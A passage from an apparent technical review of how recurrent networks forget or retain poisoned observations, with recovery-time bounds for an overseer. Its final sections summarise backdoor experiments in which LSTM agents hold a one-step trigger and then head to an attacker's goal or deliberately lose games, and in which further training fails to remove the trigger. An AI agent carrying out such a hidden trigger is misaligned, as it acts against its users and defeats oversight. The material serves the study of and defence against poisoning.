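The decay need not even be exponential. A single neuron with the rule x(t) = tanh(x(t−1) + u(t)) and bounded inputs has the echo state property, because tanh always brings two different values closer together, but it barely does so near zero. With zero input, a difference of 1 from the resting state takes about 15,000 steps to fall to 0.01. Making the tolerance ten times stricter multiplies the time by about 100, whereas in the one-number memory it only added to the time. This neuron has the property even though its update rule is not a contraction, which contradicts the argument in one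 of Singh and colleagues' proofs that the echo state property requires one.

*State-space fading memory* (2026) gives a newer definition, in which a network has fading memory with respect to a particular "memory kernel", a function that weights a past input mismatch by its age. The kernel is specific to the network, so anyone who claims that a network has fading memory must also say how fast the influence of old inputs declines.

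### The same network can forget one input and not another

Most definitions of the echo state property specify only the range of the permitted inputs. Manjunath and Jaeger (2013) argue in *Echo State Property Linked to an Input* that the range is not enough, because a network may forget its past under one input sequence and retain it under another. They define the property for a single input sequence, and it holds when the network has exactly one solution for that sequence.

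This is because tanh is steepest at zero and almost flat far from zero. Strong inputs push the neurons onto the flat parts, where two different memory states give nearly the same output, but differences can survive or even grow when weak inputs leave the neurons on the steep part. A constant input of zero is therefore the worst case for forgetting in a tanh network.

A single neuron with the rule x(t) = tanh(2x(t−1) + u(t)) can keep or forget the effect of a false observation, depending on the inputs that follow. With zero input, it can rest at 0.9575 or at −0.9575. If it starts at 0.9575, a false observation of −3 moves it to −0.795. If the true inputs afterwards are all zero, it settles at −0.9575 and stays there. If they are all 1, it passes through −0.53, −0.06, 0.71 and 0.98, and by the fifth step it is within 0.001 of the state it would have reached without the false observation. Yildiz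 and colleagues used the same neuron with a constant input of 1 as an example of a network that has the echo state property despite a large weight.

Manjunath and Jaeger also proved a law for inputs from a random source whose long-run statistics are the same in every typical run (a stationary ergodic process). For a given network and source, the echo state property holds with probability either 0 or 1, so if it holds for one typical sequence, it holds for almost all others from that source. An overseer can therefore rely on recordings of normal operation, as long as normal operation continues after the poisoning. A camera that goes dark at night or a sensor that sticks at zero is a different source and needs its own check.

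If a network lacks the echo state property, a change in its input that is too small to notice may also produce a much larger change in its memory. Manjunath proved that, for a wide class of networks, the response to an input sequence changes continuously with small changes in that sequence if and only if the network has the echo state property for it. The class includes tanh networks whose weight matrix is invertible and whose neurons all receive some input.

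Manjunath fed a four-neuron network a sine wave, with and without random noise of at most 0.001, and scaled the network's internal weights by a factor α. At α = 0.7 the network had the echo state property. At α = 0.8 it did not, and the noise changed its output disproportionately. At α = 0.9 it still lacked the property, but the outputs with and without noise were close again. Manjunath found that this partial robustness to noise depends on the network and its starting states. A few runs that agree are therefore poor evidence that a network has the echo state property.

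### The spectral radius mistake

Scaling the weight matrix W until its spectral radius, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, is below 1 does not guarantee the echo state property in a network with tanh, although reservoir designers often assume it does. The spectral radius gives the long-run factor by which repeated multiplication by W shrinks or stretches a difference between two states. A value below 1 is therefore enough in a linear network, but with tanh the spectral radius describes only what happens close to the zero state.

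Yildiz and colleagues give a counterexample with two neurons and no input:

x₁(t) = tanh(10 x₂(t−1))

x₂(t) = tanh(−0.012 x₁(t−1) + 1.1 x₂(t−1))

The spectral radius is 0.977, yet the network has three stable resting states: (0, 0), (0.999, 0.438) and (−0.999, −0.438). If the network is at rest at (0, 0) and a false observation moves the second neuron to 0.05, the network returns to (0, 0). If the observation moves that neuron to 0.1 instead, the network drifts to (0.999, 0.438) and stays there as long as the input is zero.

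The second neuron on its own would grow by about 10% per step, but a correction from the first neuron holds it back. Without tanh, the first neuron would grow in proportion to the second, so its correction would always be strong enough. However, tanh limits the first neuron to 1 and its correction to 0.012. Once the second neuron is large enough, its 10% growth exceeds the correction, and the neuron keeps growing until its own tanh stops it.

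A test with small disturbances around zero would miss this. The problem can also occur when the network receives input. In Manjunath's experiment, where the weight matrix had a spectral radius equal to α, the network lost the echo state property under a sine wave at a radius of 0.8.

A radius above 1 does not rule out forgetting either, since the neuron with weight 2 has a radius of 2 and still forgets under a constant input of 1. Both *Chasing the Echo State Property* (2018) and *Edge of stability echo state networks* (2023) repeat that, for networks with input, a radius below 1 is neither sufficient nor necessary. Singh and colleagues still make the mistake of writing that the rule enforces the behaviour the echo state property requires, though they later acknowledge that it has no general proof.

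According to Yildiz and colleagues, the rule does work for matrices that are symmetric, triangular or free of negative weights. For any other matrix, a designer can replace each weight with its absolute value and recompute the radius. If the result is below 1, the tanh network has the echo state property for every input. In the two-neuron counterexample, the radius rises from 0.977 to 1.2, so the test correctly gives no guarantee.

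### What a check can establish

If an overseer proves that a network has the echo state property for all inputs within a fixed range, and its memory is bounded, then the effect of any poisoned observation in that range must fade once the agent and its clean twin receive the same inputs again. A single time limit covers every case, but the proof does not show how long it is. The proof also does not apply while the agent's own actions keep the two runs' inputs different. A network with this property can still retain a false observation until the end of the T-maze.

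If the property fails, at least one input history permits two different memory sequences. This is a warning, but it doesn't show that a poisoned observation can cause lasting harm. On the circle, all contamination disappears even though the property fails, and in the two-number memory, a false input never reaches the part that persists. To show that harm is possible, the overseer has to find a false observation and a realistic sequence of later inputs that keep the poisoned run's memory different from the clean run's.

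These checks are often inconclusive because most of the available tests are sufficient conditions, so a network that fails one may still forget everything. The overseer can then try a less strict test, or check only whether the network forgets under the inputs the agent will receive, including the quietest ones.

Simulation can help with the narrower question. The overseer starts many copies of the network from different memory states, gives them the same recorded inputs, and checks whether they converge. Manjunath did this over 500 inputs, with 1,000 starting states for a two-neuron network and 50 for a 250-neuron network, and found that the copies converged to a single point when the weights were small. If the copies stay apart, the property may fail for that input, or the run may have been too short. Manjunath and Jaeger add that differences which grow during a short test may still shrink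 later, because a network can amplify them under some inputs and reduce them under others. If the copies converge, the evidence favours forgetting, but 50 points sample a 250-dimensional space very sparsely and could miss a small region from which the network never returns.

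## Calculating an upper limit on recovery time

A proof that a network has the echo state property shows that contamination fades, but it sets no deadline. Contraction is a stricter condition that does. An update rule is a contraction if there is a factor q below 1 such that, for any two memory states x and x̂ and any input u,

‖f(x, u) − f(x̂, u)‖ ≤ q ‖x − x̂‖

The double bars stand for straight-line distance. Miller and Hardt (2019), in *Stable Recurrent Models*, call a network with this property stable.

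### The contraction bound

Suppose that when the poisoning stops, the memories of the poisoned run and its clean twin are a distance d apart. After one more step the distance is at most qd, after two steps q²d, and after k steps q^k d. It is below a tolerance ε once

k > ln(d/ε) / ln(1/q)

The gap cannot widen again later, so this gives a true upper limit on the recovery time.

In a tanh network, an overseer can calculate q from the weights. Both runs receive the same input, so subtracting one sum inside tanh from the other cancels the input and leaves W(x − x̂). The slope of tanh never exceeds 1, so tanh cannot increase this difference. The norm ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can lengthen any vector. If ‖W‖ is below 1, the network is a contraction with q = ‖W‖.

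In a network of 100 tanh units with ‖W‖ = 0.9, each entry of the memory lies between −1 and 1, so two memories can differ by at most 2 in each entry and are at most √(100 × 2²) = 20 apart. Since 20 × 0.9^k falls below 0.01 at k = 73, every run must come within 0.01 of its clean twin within 73 steps of the end of the attack. This limit holds for any false observation, however extreme, for an attack of any length, and for any later inputs, which are more cases than any set of test runs could cover.

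The upper limit on recovery time is lower if an overseer can cap the size of the false input. If a single false observation moves the memory by at most 1, the limit is 44 steps. If the attacker interferes at every step, each new gap of up to 1 adds to what remains of the earlier ones, and the total stays below 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The limit is then 66 steps. In general, the bound on the total gap is proportional to 1/(1 − q), as *Echo State Networks as State-Space Models* (2025) points out, so a network that forgets slowly is also more sensitive to a long run of small errors.

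The same source gives the factor for a reservoir with leaking rate α as (1 − α) + α‖W‖. A leaking rate of 0.1 would raise the 100-unit network's factor from 0.9 to 0.99 and its limit from 73 steps to 757.

### Errors that grow before they fade

An error that must eventually disappear can first become much larger. Consider a linear memory of two units, in which each unit keeps 0.9 of its old value and the first also receives ten times the old value of the second:

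x₁(t) = 0.9 x₁(t−1) + 10 x₂(t−1) + u₁(t)

x₂(t) = 0.9 x₂(t−1) + u₂(t)

Both eigenvalues of the weight matrix are 0.9, but they don't determine the recovery time by themselves. Suppose a false observation makes the second unit too large by 1. After k steps, the error in that unit is 0.9^k, which falls below 1% of its original size in 44 steps. The error in the first unit is 10k × 0.9^(k−1), which is still about 4.7 at step 44.

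| Steps after the false observation | Error in the first unit | Error in the second unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 38.7 | 0.35 |
| 44 | 4.7 | 0.0097 |
| 112 | 0.0093 | 0.000008 |

The error in the first unit peaks at about 39 and drops below 0.01 only at step 112. An overseer who looked at the memory just after the false observation would greatly underestimate the harm it could do ten steps later.

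The norm of this matrix is about 10.1, so the simple contraction test fails. *Echo State Networks as State-Space Models* calls that test conservative and offers a version that weights units differently when measuring distance. If errors in the first unit count for only 1/500 of their size, the factor per step becomes 0.910. Converting back to unweighted distance multiplies the bound by 500, which allows for the early growth. The resulting limit is 115 steps, three more than the true recovery time. The method also works for tanh units, because tanh narrows the difference in each unit separately. Finding good weights for a large network is harder, but standard optimisation software can search for them.

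This kind of growth cannot occur if the weight matrix is normal, meaning that multiplying it by its transpose gives the same product in either order. Symmetric and orthogonal matrices are normal. Mayer (2015) explains in *Input anticipating critical reservoirs show power law forgetting of unexpected input events* that the eigenvalue test and the norm test always give the same result for a normal matrix.

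### Forgetting more slowly than exponentially

As q approaches 1, the limit on recovery time grows without bound, and at q = 1 the formula gives no limit. A network at this critical point may still forget, but much more slowly. Mayer built networks that do this by adjusting their weights in training until the expected inputs placed every neuron at the steepest point of its response curve, where the slope is 1. A small difference between two runs then hardly changes from one step to the next, and only the slight bend in the curve brings the runs together.

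One 15-neuron network learned to expect a stream of letters built from the blocks ABAD and ACAE in random order. Mayer then copied it exactly and gave one of the two networks a single letter that broke the pattern. The gap between them shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√t, as slowly as in the single neuron x(t) = tanh(x(t−1) + u(t)) with zero input.

When the two copies instead received different blocks that both fitted the pattern, they agreed again after five steps, so the network retained surprising input longer than ordinary input. In another test, both copies kept receiving letters that broke the pattern, and the gap between them shrank exponentially because the repeated surprises pushed the neurons away from the critical point. In such a network, a false reading that breaks the pattern therefore lasts longest when the inputs after it fit the pattern.

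Mayer had to tune these networks exactly, and ordinary training is unlikely to reach the critical point by accident. But a network near that point can still follow the slow forgetting curve for a long time before its forgetting becomes exponential.

### Conditions for LSTMs and GRUs

Contraction is harder to prove for a gated network. A difference in memory also changes the gates, and these decide how much of the memory survives. Control engineers therefore often aim for a more flexible property, incremental input-to-state stability, or δISS. A network has it if any two runs satisfy

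‖x(t) − x̂(t)‖ ≤ β(‖x(0) − x̂(0)‖, t) + γ(largest input difference so far)

The function β grows with the initial gap and falls to zero over time. The function γ grows with the difference between the inputs and is zero if they are identical. During an attack, γ limits how far apart the runs can drift. Once the attack ends, the overseer can reset t to 0. The inputs then agree, so γ is zero and β alone limits the remaining gap. For a contraction, β is q^t times the initial gap.

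A property with a similar name, input-to-state stability (ISS), is not enough because it limits the size of the memory but not the distance between two runs. For example, a memory could halve at every step when the input is 0 and follow x(t) = tanh(2x(t−1)) when the input is 1. It can never grow large, so it has ISS. But under a constant input of 1, runs that start on opposite sides of zero settle in different states.

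Two published conditions for LSTMs establish only ISS. One is from *LSTM Neural Networks* (Bonassi, Terzi and colleagues, 2019). The other, from *Infinity-Norm-Based Input-to-State-Stable Long Short-Term Memory Networks* (De Carli, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2025), is easier to check because it involves fewer weights. Under ISS, the starting state's effect on the size limit must vanish, but its effect on the state itself can persist, as the example shows, although the 2019 paper says that it vanishes. Neither condition therefore gives an overseer a recovery time.

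Miller and Hardt found a condition under which an LSTM is a contraction, if one takes enough successive steps together. It depends on the highest value F that any forget gate can reach. For each unit, add up the absolute values of the weights through which the previous output affects a gate or the new content, and take the largest total. These totals must stay below the following limits (for the new content, the total may equal the limit):

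| Highest forget gate | Input and output gates: 1 − F | New content: (1 − F)/4 | Forget gate: (1 − F)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.0001 |

An LSTM with a forget gate of 0.99 has a memory of about 100 steps. It would pass this test only if its gates depended almost entirely on the current input rather than on its stored state.

The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, is a simpler relative of the LSTM. Its memory is a weighted average of the old state and new content n(t):

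x(t) = z(t) x(t−1) + (1 − z(t)) n(t)

The update gate z(t) sets how much of the old state the unit keeps. A reset gate sets how much of the old state goes into the new content. Bonassi, Farina and Scattolini (2020), in *On the stability properties of Gated Recurrent Units neural networks*, proved that a GRU whose memory starts between −1 and 1 has δISS if

a (b/4 + R) < 1 − c (1 + N) / (4(1 − Z))

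Here a, b and c are the totals of the recurrent weights that feed the new content, the reset gate and the update gate, respectively. They are computed as for the LSTM. R and Z are the highest values that the reset and update gates can reach, and N is the largest possible value of the new content. The factors of 1/4 come from the slope of the gate function, which is never more than 1/4. If the update gate can reach 0.99, dividing by 1 − Z multiplies by 100, so c must be below 0.04 even in the most favourable case.

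A GRU can satisfy this condition and still forget slowly. Suppose neither gate depends on the memory, so b and c are zero, and aR = 0.5. The condition holds easily, but if the update gate stays at 0.99, the guaranteed factor per step is only 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.995, and an error may take 919 steps to fall to 1% of its initial size.

### A recovery-time limit for LSTMs

Earlier work had shown under what conditions an LSTM must recover, but not how long recovery could take. Yoshihara and colleagues calculated an upper limit on that time using only the network's weights and the permitted range of its inputs.

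They begin by working out which memory states the LSTM can be in. Its gated output always lies between −1 and 1. From this and the input range, one can calculate the highest values F, I and O of the forget, input and output gates, and the largest new content N. Since a cell gains at most I × N per step, the general limit of 1/(1 − F) on its content tightens to

C = I N / (1 − F)

for any cell that starts below that level. The gated output then cannot exceed O × tanh(C), which is less than the 1 assumed at the start. With smaller outputs the gates cannot open as far, so one can repeat the calculation and obtain tighter limits. Each round yields a smaller set of memory states that the LSTM, once inside, can never leave. Mathematicians call this an invariant set. A memory that starts at zero, as LSTMs usually do, is inside it from the beginning.

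Rounds after the first can lower the limit considerably. One example is an LSTM with one cell, inputs between −1 and 1, and no bias terms, where every gate and the new content have an input weight of 0.05 and a recurrent weight of 0.5. The first round gives a limit of 0.87 on the cell's absolute value, and further rounds lower it to about 0.07.

The next part of the method compares two runs inside this set. Let Δc be the distance between their cell states and Δh the distance between their gated outputs. If the runs receive the same input, then after one step

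Δc(t+1) ≤ F Δc(t) + p Δh(t)

Δh(t+1) ≤ O F Δc(t) + (O p + r) Δh(t)

A difference in output can affect the cells through the forget gate, the input gate and the new content, and p accounts for all three. The coefficient r accounts for the effect of the difference through the output gate. Yoshihara and colleagues arrange the four coefficients in a two-by-two matrix and prove that the LSTM has δISS if the spectral radius of this matrix is below 1.

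The spectral radius is a valid test here, unlike for the weights of a tanh network, because these inequalities limit differences of any size throughout the invariant set. In the one-cell example, the first round gives a spectral radius of 0.974, so about 176 steps are enough for each hundredfold reduction in the long run. After many rounds, the radius is 0.662 and about 11 steps are enough.

To calculate a recovery time from this, Yoshihara and colleagues take the largest distance between any two states in the set and multiply it by the spectral radius to the power t and by a factor μ(t) that allows for early growth. The upper limit is the time after which this product, converted into a difference in output, stays below the tolerance. For the two-unit matrix with the 39-fold growth, their formula gives 112 steps, the same as the direct calculation. An LSTM with several layers needs further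 factors because the error remaining in each layer carries over to the next. With two layers the extra factor is t + 1, so recovery takes longer but still occurs.

This limit, like the 73-step limit for the tanh network, covers attacks of any length whose inputs stay within the permitted range. It does not hold if an attacker can send a value outside that range, so the agent has to clip its inputs before they reach the network.

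### Comparing the limit with measurements

Yoshihara and colleagues first tried the method on 20 one-cell LSTMs with random weights. They held the input at 0.5, raised it to 1 for a single step, and measured how long the output took to recover. With only the first round of limits, some networks failed the test. Twenty more rounds lowered the spectral radius by 32% on average, and all 20 networks passed. The calculated limits also moved closer to the measured times and correlated more strongly with them, although the researchers counted infinite limits as 100 steps when they computed the correlation.

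They then tested a 22-cell LSTM on the two-tank system. For eleven steps, they raised both water-level readings by 1, 5 or 9 on a scale from 0 to 10. They compared an ordinary network with one trained on data containing random pulses and one trained with the penalty for slow recovery. The table gives results for the smallest and largest errors, and for the strongest of three kinds of pulse training.

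| Training | Average prediction error | Recovery time, readings off by 1 | Recovery time, readings off by 9 | Calculated limit | Largest deviation, readings off by 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.007 | 21.31 | 24.39 | infinite | 1.23 |
| With strong pulses | 0.012 | 4.49 | 4.90 | infinite | 5.88 |
| With the penalty | 0.010 | 0.86 | 1.04 | 19.32 | 2.80 |

The network trained with the penalty recovered more than 20 times as fast as the ordinary one, and it was the only one of the three with a finite upper limit on recovery time. But that limit was about 19 times the longest recovery measured. The ordinary network's spectral radius was about 150 billion, so the method gave no finite limit, but the network still recovered in all three tests.

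Yoshihara and colleagues do not state the unit of these times, but the figures are consistent with 100 simulation steps per unit. If so, the run ended 24.9 units after the poisoning, and the ordinary network came within tolerance only about half a unit before the end of the longest test. This is weak evidence that it stayed within tolerance.

The network with the penalty recovered faster but had a larger initial error. When the readings were off by 1, its prediction deviated by up to 0.21, compared with at most 0.03 for the ordinary network. For a controller that must never exceed a safe level, even briefly, the ordinary network could be the better choice despite its slower recovery. The overseer therefore needs to know the size of the error as well as the limit on recovery time.

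### Training for a shorter recovery

The penalty adds to the training loss any amount by which the spectral radius exceeds 1 − ε. With ε = 0.05, the value used for the network in the table, training brought the radius down to 0.948. That network's prediction error was about 40% higher than the ordinary network's. Yoshihara and colleagues found the trade-off between recovery time and accuracy in a separate series, by raising ε from 0.1 to 0.5.

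Bonassi, Farina and colleagues (2021), in *On Recurrent Neural Networks for learning-based control*, recommend a similar penalty for several types of network, but only if the system being modeled is stable. The effect of adding a bucket of water to a tank with an outflow gradually fades, so a model of the tank should forget it too. When a disturbance permanently tips a system from one state into another, the effect doesn't fade, and a network that must forget will model that system badly. Yoshihara and colleagues also warn that their method can do harm when the system is unstable. They expect the network to become less accurate and the limit less precise as tasks depend more on long-term memory.

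### Why the limits are so loose

A calculated limit has to hold for the worst case, and the usual methods assume a worse case than any that can occur. They treat every gate as reaching its highest value at the same moment, even if no single input could cause that. They replace whole matrices with their norms, which ignores that one connection may cancel the effect of another. In the two-tank network, they reduce the differences in 22 cells and 22 outputs to two numbers. They also start from the largest gap in the permitted set, while a false observation may produce a much smaller one.

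Hilgert and Schwung (2025), in *Stability Analysis of Soft Sensor-Based Control Systems*, attribute the strict conditions on GRUs to worst-case norms and slopes. They know of no proof for gated networks that avoids this problem without restricting the network's design, so they changed a GRU's gates to allow a less conservative proof. The altered network matched ordinary GRUs and LSTMs on a benchmark of aircraft-engine data. *Chaos-Free Networks are Stable Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) analyses another gated design, in which the new content depends only on the input, so an error in memory cannot re-enter through the new content.

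Like the tests for the echo state property, these conditions are only sufficient, so a network can fail them and still recover, as the ordinary two-tank network did. If a network fails, the overseer can try a weighted distance or a narrower range of inputs, and then measure the recovery directly.

Miller and Hardt took this last approach with LSTMs that they had trained on text without any constraint, and which did not meet the conditions for contraction. They fed the networks real text and used an optimiser to search for pairs of memory states that stayed as far apart as possible. Even these pairs moved closer together over about 80 steps in the character-level network and about 100 in the word-level one. This is good evidence that the networks forget while reading ordinary text, but the optimiser may have missed the worst pair, and unusual text might keep two memories apart for longer.

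### What a contracting network cannot remember

The calculation that limits contamination also limits useful memory. Miller and Hardt proved that one can replace a contracting network with a copy that starts from zero at every step and reads only the last k inputs. If the inputs can move the memory by at most B per step, the two memories differ by at most ε as long as

k ≥ ln(B / ((1 − q) ε)) / ln(1/q)

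For q = 0.9, B = 1 and ε = 0.01, a window of 66 inputs is enough. The repeated attack on the tanh network gave the same number, because in both cases the old inputs contribute at most 10 in total and their contribution shrinks by a tenth at every step. A false observation then leaves the copy completely after 66 steps. The copy requires more computation, because it has to process the whole window again for each new output.

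On many tasks, the restriction reduces performance only slightly. Miller and Hardt trained networks with and without it on four tasks. Plain tanh networks did about equally well either way. Contracting LSTMs matched unrestricted ones at predicting the notes of Bach chorales, and scored 94.6 against 95.1 at labelling the words in travel requests. They did clearly worse at predicting the next word of a text, with a perplexity of 113.2 against 95.7 (lower is better). The unrestricted LSTMs also forgot within about 100 steps on real text, so some of that gap may come from the strict test rather than from forgetting itself.

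Miller and Hardt conjecture that a network with a finite window can always replace a recurrent network trained in practice. Their evidence comes from language and music, where recent inputs matter most. They argue that when contracting and unrestricted networks perform equally well, either the task does not need long memory or the unrestricted network lacks it.

The T-maze does require the agent to remember its first observation, so every contracting network has the same trade-off there as the one-number memory. If the first observation must still have a tenth of its original effect after a corridor of 100 steps, q must be at least 0.977. With that q, the contraction bound does not guarantee that a false observation will fall to 1% of its original effect in fewer than 200 steps. A readout with very large weights could use a fainter trace, but it would amplify noise and contamination by the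 same amount. If the corridor can be any length, no contracting network can solve the maze reliably, and the agent needs a memory in which some differences do not shrink.

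## Finding memories that never decay

Multistable networks, which have several stable states, can hold an observation for as long as the task requires, whether it is true or false.

### One neuron that stores one bit

Under zero input, the neuron x(t) = tanh(2x(t−1) + u(t)) has resting states at 0.9575, −0.9575 and 0. The one at 0 is unstable because each step nearly doubles any small deviation from it. Every positive state therefore converges to 0.9575 and every negative state to −0.9575, so the sign of the state works as a one-bit memory.

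Suppose the neuron rests at 0.9575 and receives a single false observation of −1.5, followed by zeros. The state drops to 0.39, which is still positive, and then climbs through 0.66, 0.86 and 0.94. Five steps after the false observation, it is within 0.001 of where it began. The false observation of −3 described earlier instead flips the memory to −0.9575, where it stays as long as the input is zero. An input of about −1.915 separates the two outcomes because it cancels 2 × 0.9575 and leaves the state at 0.

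Near either resting state, the rule shrinks a small difference to about a sixth of its size each step. An overseer who tested this neuron only with small disturbances would see it recover within a few steps and could easily conclude that it has a short memory.

Inputs too weak to flip the memory on their own may flip it together. The table shows how many identical false readings in a row it takes to flip a memory that starts at 0.9575 and receives zero input afterwards.

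| Each false reading | Readings in a row needed to flip the memory |
|---|---|
| −3 | 1 |
| −1.5 | 2 |
| −1 | 3 |
| −0.6 | 12 |
| −0.5 | no number is enough |

The last two rows differ because of the resting states. Under a constant input u, a resting state satisfies x = tanh(2x + u). As u moves away from zero, the unstable resting state and one of the stable ones approach each other. They meet where the slope of the rule is 1, so 2(1 − x²) = 1, which gives x = ±0.707 and an input of magnitude about 0.533. Any stronger constant input leaves only one resting state, which has the same sign as the input.

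Because the rule is symmetric, the table also shows how later inputs can erase a false memory. If the neuron has flipped to −0.9575, true readings of 0.6 bring it back to the positive side in 12 steps. If they stop after 11, it falls back to −0.9575. Readings that stay between −0.5 and 0.5 cannot erase the memory, however they vary, because a state at or below −0.802 stays in that range under such inputs.

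Strong inputs also erase true memories. A long series of true readings of −0.6 would also flip the clean twin, and the two runs would then agree because neither still held the original fact.

### The echo index

Ceni, Ashwin and colleagues (2020), in *The Echo Index and multistability in input-driven recurrent neural networks*, introduced a way to count the memories that a network can keep apart. They fix one input sequence and look for stable responses to it. A stable response is a sequence of memory states that follows the update rule at every step and attracts all runs that start close enough to it, within a time limit that doesn't depend on when they start. The network has echo index n for that input sequence if

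- it has n stable responses,
- these always stay at least some minimum distance apart, and
- together they attract every starting state, except for a set whose volume one can make as small as one likes.

The exception in the last condition covers boundaries between responses, such as state 0 in the one-neuron example. That neuron has echo index 2 for zero input and for any input that stays within ±0.5, and echo index 1 for a constant input of 0.6. Some networks have no echo index for a given input, for example because their memory moves chaotically and never settles into one of a finite number of responses.

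The echo index can change with the input while the weights stay the same. Ceni and colleagues demonstrated this with a single neuron that follows x(t) = tanh(1.01x(t−1) + w u(t)), where u(t) is random noise between −1 and 1 and w sets its strength. Without noise, the neuron rests at about 0.17 or −0.17. They ran it from ten starting states at each of three noise strengths:

| Noise strength w | Echo index | Behaviour |
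|---|---|---|
| 0.0006 | 2 | Each run stays near 0.17 or −0.17, depending on where it started |
| 0.01 | 1 | All runs merge into one, which switches between the two sides |
| 0.05 | 1 | All runs merge into one, which wanders around zero |

The threshold is at a strength of about 0.0007. Noise of 0.01 is tiny for a neuron whose state ranges from −1 to 1, but it makes a permanent memory temporary. An overseer who tested this neuron only with a slightly noisy sensor would miss a memory that becomes permanent whenever the sensor goes quiet.

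Ceni and colleagues proved a general result for each end of this range. Suppose a network has n stable resting states under a constant input, and nearby states move closer to each one by at least a fixed factor per step. The network then keeps at least n stable responses when the input varies slightly around that constant. When inputs are large enough, a tanh network has only one response, and every run converges to it, even if the network feeds its output back into its memory.

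The second result also requires that the inputs not point in certain directions. Suppose a neuron receives the difference between two sensor readings. If both readings rise by the same amount, the neuron's input doesn't change, so even very large readings may not push it onto the flat part of tanh. An overseer therefore cannot assume that every strong signal erases every memory.

For a single input sequence, a network can have the echo state property without having an echo index of 1. Ceni and colleagues give an example in which the memory is a single number x, multiplied at each step by the input u: x(t+1) = tanh(u(t) x(t) / (1 + |x(t)|)). The input is 2/3 at every past step and 1.5 from now on. The past inputs shrink every difference, so the only possible sequence of memory states is zero at every step, and the echo state property holds. But from now on zero is unstable, so even the slightest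 disturbance grows until the memory approaches 0.41 or −0.41, and its effect lasts forever. The network has no echo index for this input sequence because its only solution is not stable.

### Tasks that require a lasting memory

When the right action depends on an event that may have happened any number of steps earlier, training favors weights that give the network several stable responses.

Ceni and colleagues trained a 500-neuron network on a task of this kind. It received two continuous signals and had to copy one of them to its output. After an "on" pulse it had to copy the first signal, and after an "off" pulse it had to copy the second. The pulses lasted one step each and arrived about once every 100 steps, so most of the time the input didn't indicate which signal to copy. A second output kept track of the current setting and fed it back into the network.

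After training, the researchers turned the pulses off and started the network from 100 random memory states. Every run converged to one of two responses, one for each setting. A hundred starts cannot rule out a third response in a 500-dimensional space, but the result is consistent with what the task requires.

A false "on" pulse would make such a network copy the wrong signal until the next real pulse of either kind, which would put the network and its clean twin into the same setting. If each kind has a 1% chance of arriving at any step, the contamination would last about 50 steps on average, but without further pulses it would be permanent.

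Pascanu and Jaeger (2010), in *A Neurodynamical Model for Working Memory*, built a network that read an image of printed text one column of pixels at a time and counted how many curly brackets were still open, up to six. They attached six memory units, each either on or off, to a reservoir of 1,200 neurons. Trained connections kept each unit in its current state until a bracket appeared. In the tests, the network had to hold a count for 97 columns on average and for as many as 691, longer than the reservoir's fading memory alone could have lasted. The longest gap in its training data was 248 columns.

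The researchers had made the most likely next character depend on the number of open brackets, so the network used the count to predict that character. The network was wrong 24.8% of the time, close to the lowest achievable error rate of 20%. A network without the memory units was wrong 83.8% of the time.

This network acquired false memories without being attacked. Over 30 runs, it made an average of 67 counting errors per 35,000 characters. About 60 of these were false alarms, in which it mistook another character, most often "@" or "(", for a curly bracket. It never changed the count by more than one at a time or entered a meaningless combination of units, which suggests that the errors came from reading the characters, not from storing the count. It stored a misread "@" the same way as a real bracket.

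Pascanu and Jaeger corrected the count after each error, so their experiment did not measure how long an error would last. Later brackets would probably not have corrected the error, because each one raises or lowers the true and false counts by the same amount.

### LSTM agents trained to hold a trigger

In two older experiments, researchers trained LSTM agents to remember a brief signal and then act against their users' interests. Both experiments used small networks in simulated worlds, and they provide little evidence about agents that nobody has tampered with.

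The first is the grid-world agent of Yang and colleagues, which changed its destination after a coloured patch appeared for one step. The agent had two LSTM layers, with 64 and 32 units, and trained on 17-by-17 grids with 30 holes. The researchers then tested it 1,000 times on each of several other grids, and the table gives some of the results.

| Grid | Reached the user's destination without the patch | Reached the attacker's destination after the patch |
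|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7, 7 holes | 94.6% | 54.9% |
| 19 × 19, 19 holes | 96.2% | 99.4% |
| 27 × 27, 27 holes | 79.5% | 99.6% |
| 23 × 23, no holes | 0% | 100% |

On large grids, the agent almost always held the trigger until it arrived. On the smallest grid it often failed, which Yang and colleagues suggest happened because its cells had not yet settled into a steady pattern when the patch appeared. On the empty 23 × 23 grid, it went to the attacker's destination every time, even without the patch. Harmless observations seem to have moved its goal cells between steps 23 and 30. All the trials on that grid were identical, so they count as a single case.

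The effect lasted until the end of each run, but the runs were short. In the runs with a patch at step 12 on a 27 × 27 grid, the agent needed at least 14 more steps to reach the top row. Yang and colleagues did not run the agent for thousands of steps after the patch, so it is unknown whether its goal cells had stable states or only decayed slowly.

*BACKDOORL* (Wang, Javed and colleagues, 2021) used a trigger that required no access to the victim's sensors. The researchers trained agents with a two-layer LSTM to play two-player games between simulated robots. If the opponent stood still for a while, the victim switched to a policy of losing as quickly as possible. They simulated 1,000 games in each setting.

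| Game | Wins without trigger | Wins after trigger | Draws without trigger | Draws after trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal, four-legged robots | 49.9% | 23.8% | 5.1% | 2.4% |
| Run to Goal, humanoid robots | 47.1% | 9.9% | 0.7% | 69.3% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 49.9% | 17.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sumo | 28.1% | 10.9% | 42.2% | 54.7% |

The victim's win rate fell by 17 to 37 percentage points. In Run to Goal with humanoid robots, its loss rate also fell, from 52.2% to 20.8%, because most matches ended in a draw, although Wang and colleagues write that the loss rate rose in every game.

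Wang and colleagues tested triggers lasting 5 to 100 steps rather than single observations, and longer triggers generally did more damage. In You Shall Not Pass, the victim won 27.8% of games after a 5-step trigger, 19.9% after 10 steps and none after 30 or more. In a sample of 500 games, most ended after 60 to 70 steps, so the victim had to remember a long trigger for only a short time.

The experiment is weak evidence for a memory that never decays. Wang and colleagues write that an LSTM's memory gradually decays over hundreds of steps, so they trained the victim to lose quickly. A robot that has fallen over may also lose the game whether or not the trigger is still in its memory.

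They also tried to remove the backdoor by training the victims further on 1,000 normal games. With the trigger present, the win rate rose by 7 to 15 points in three games and fell by 5 in the fourth. Another 500 rounds of training made almost no difference. The trigger rarely occurs in normal play, so training on normal games does little to change the network's response to it.

### Detectors that watch the agent's actions

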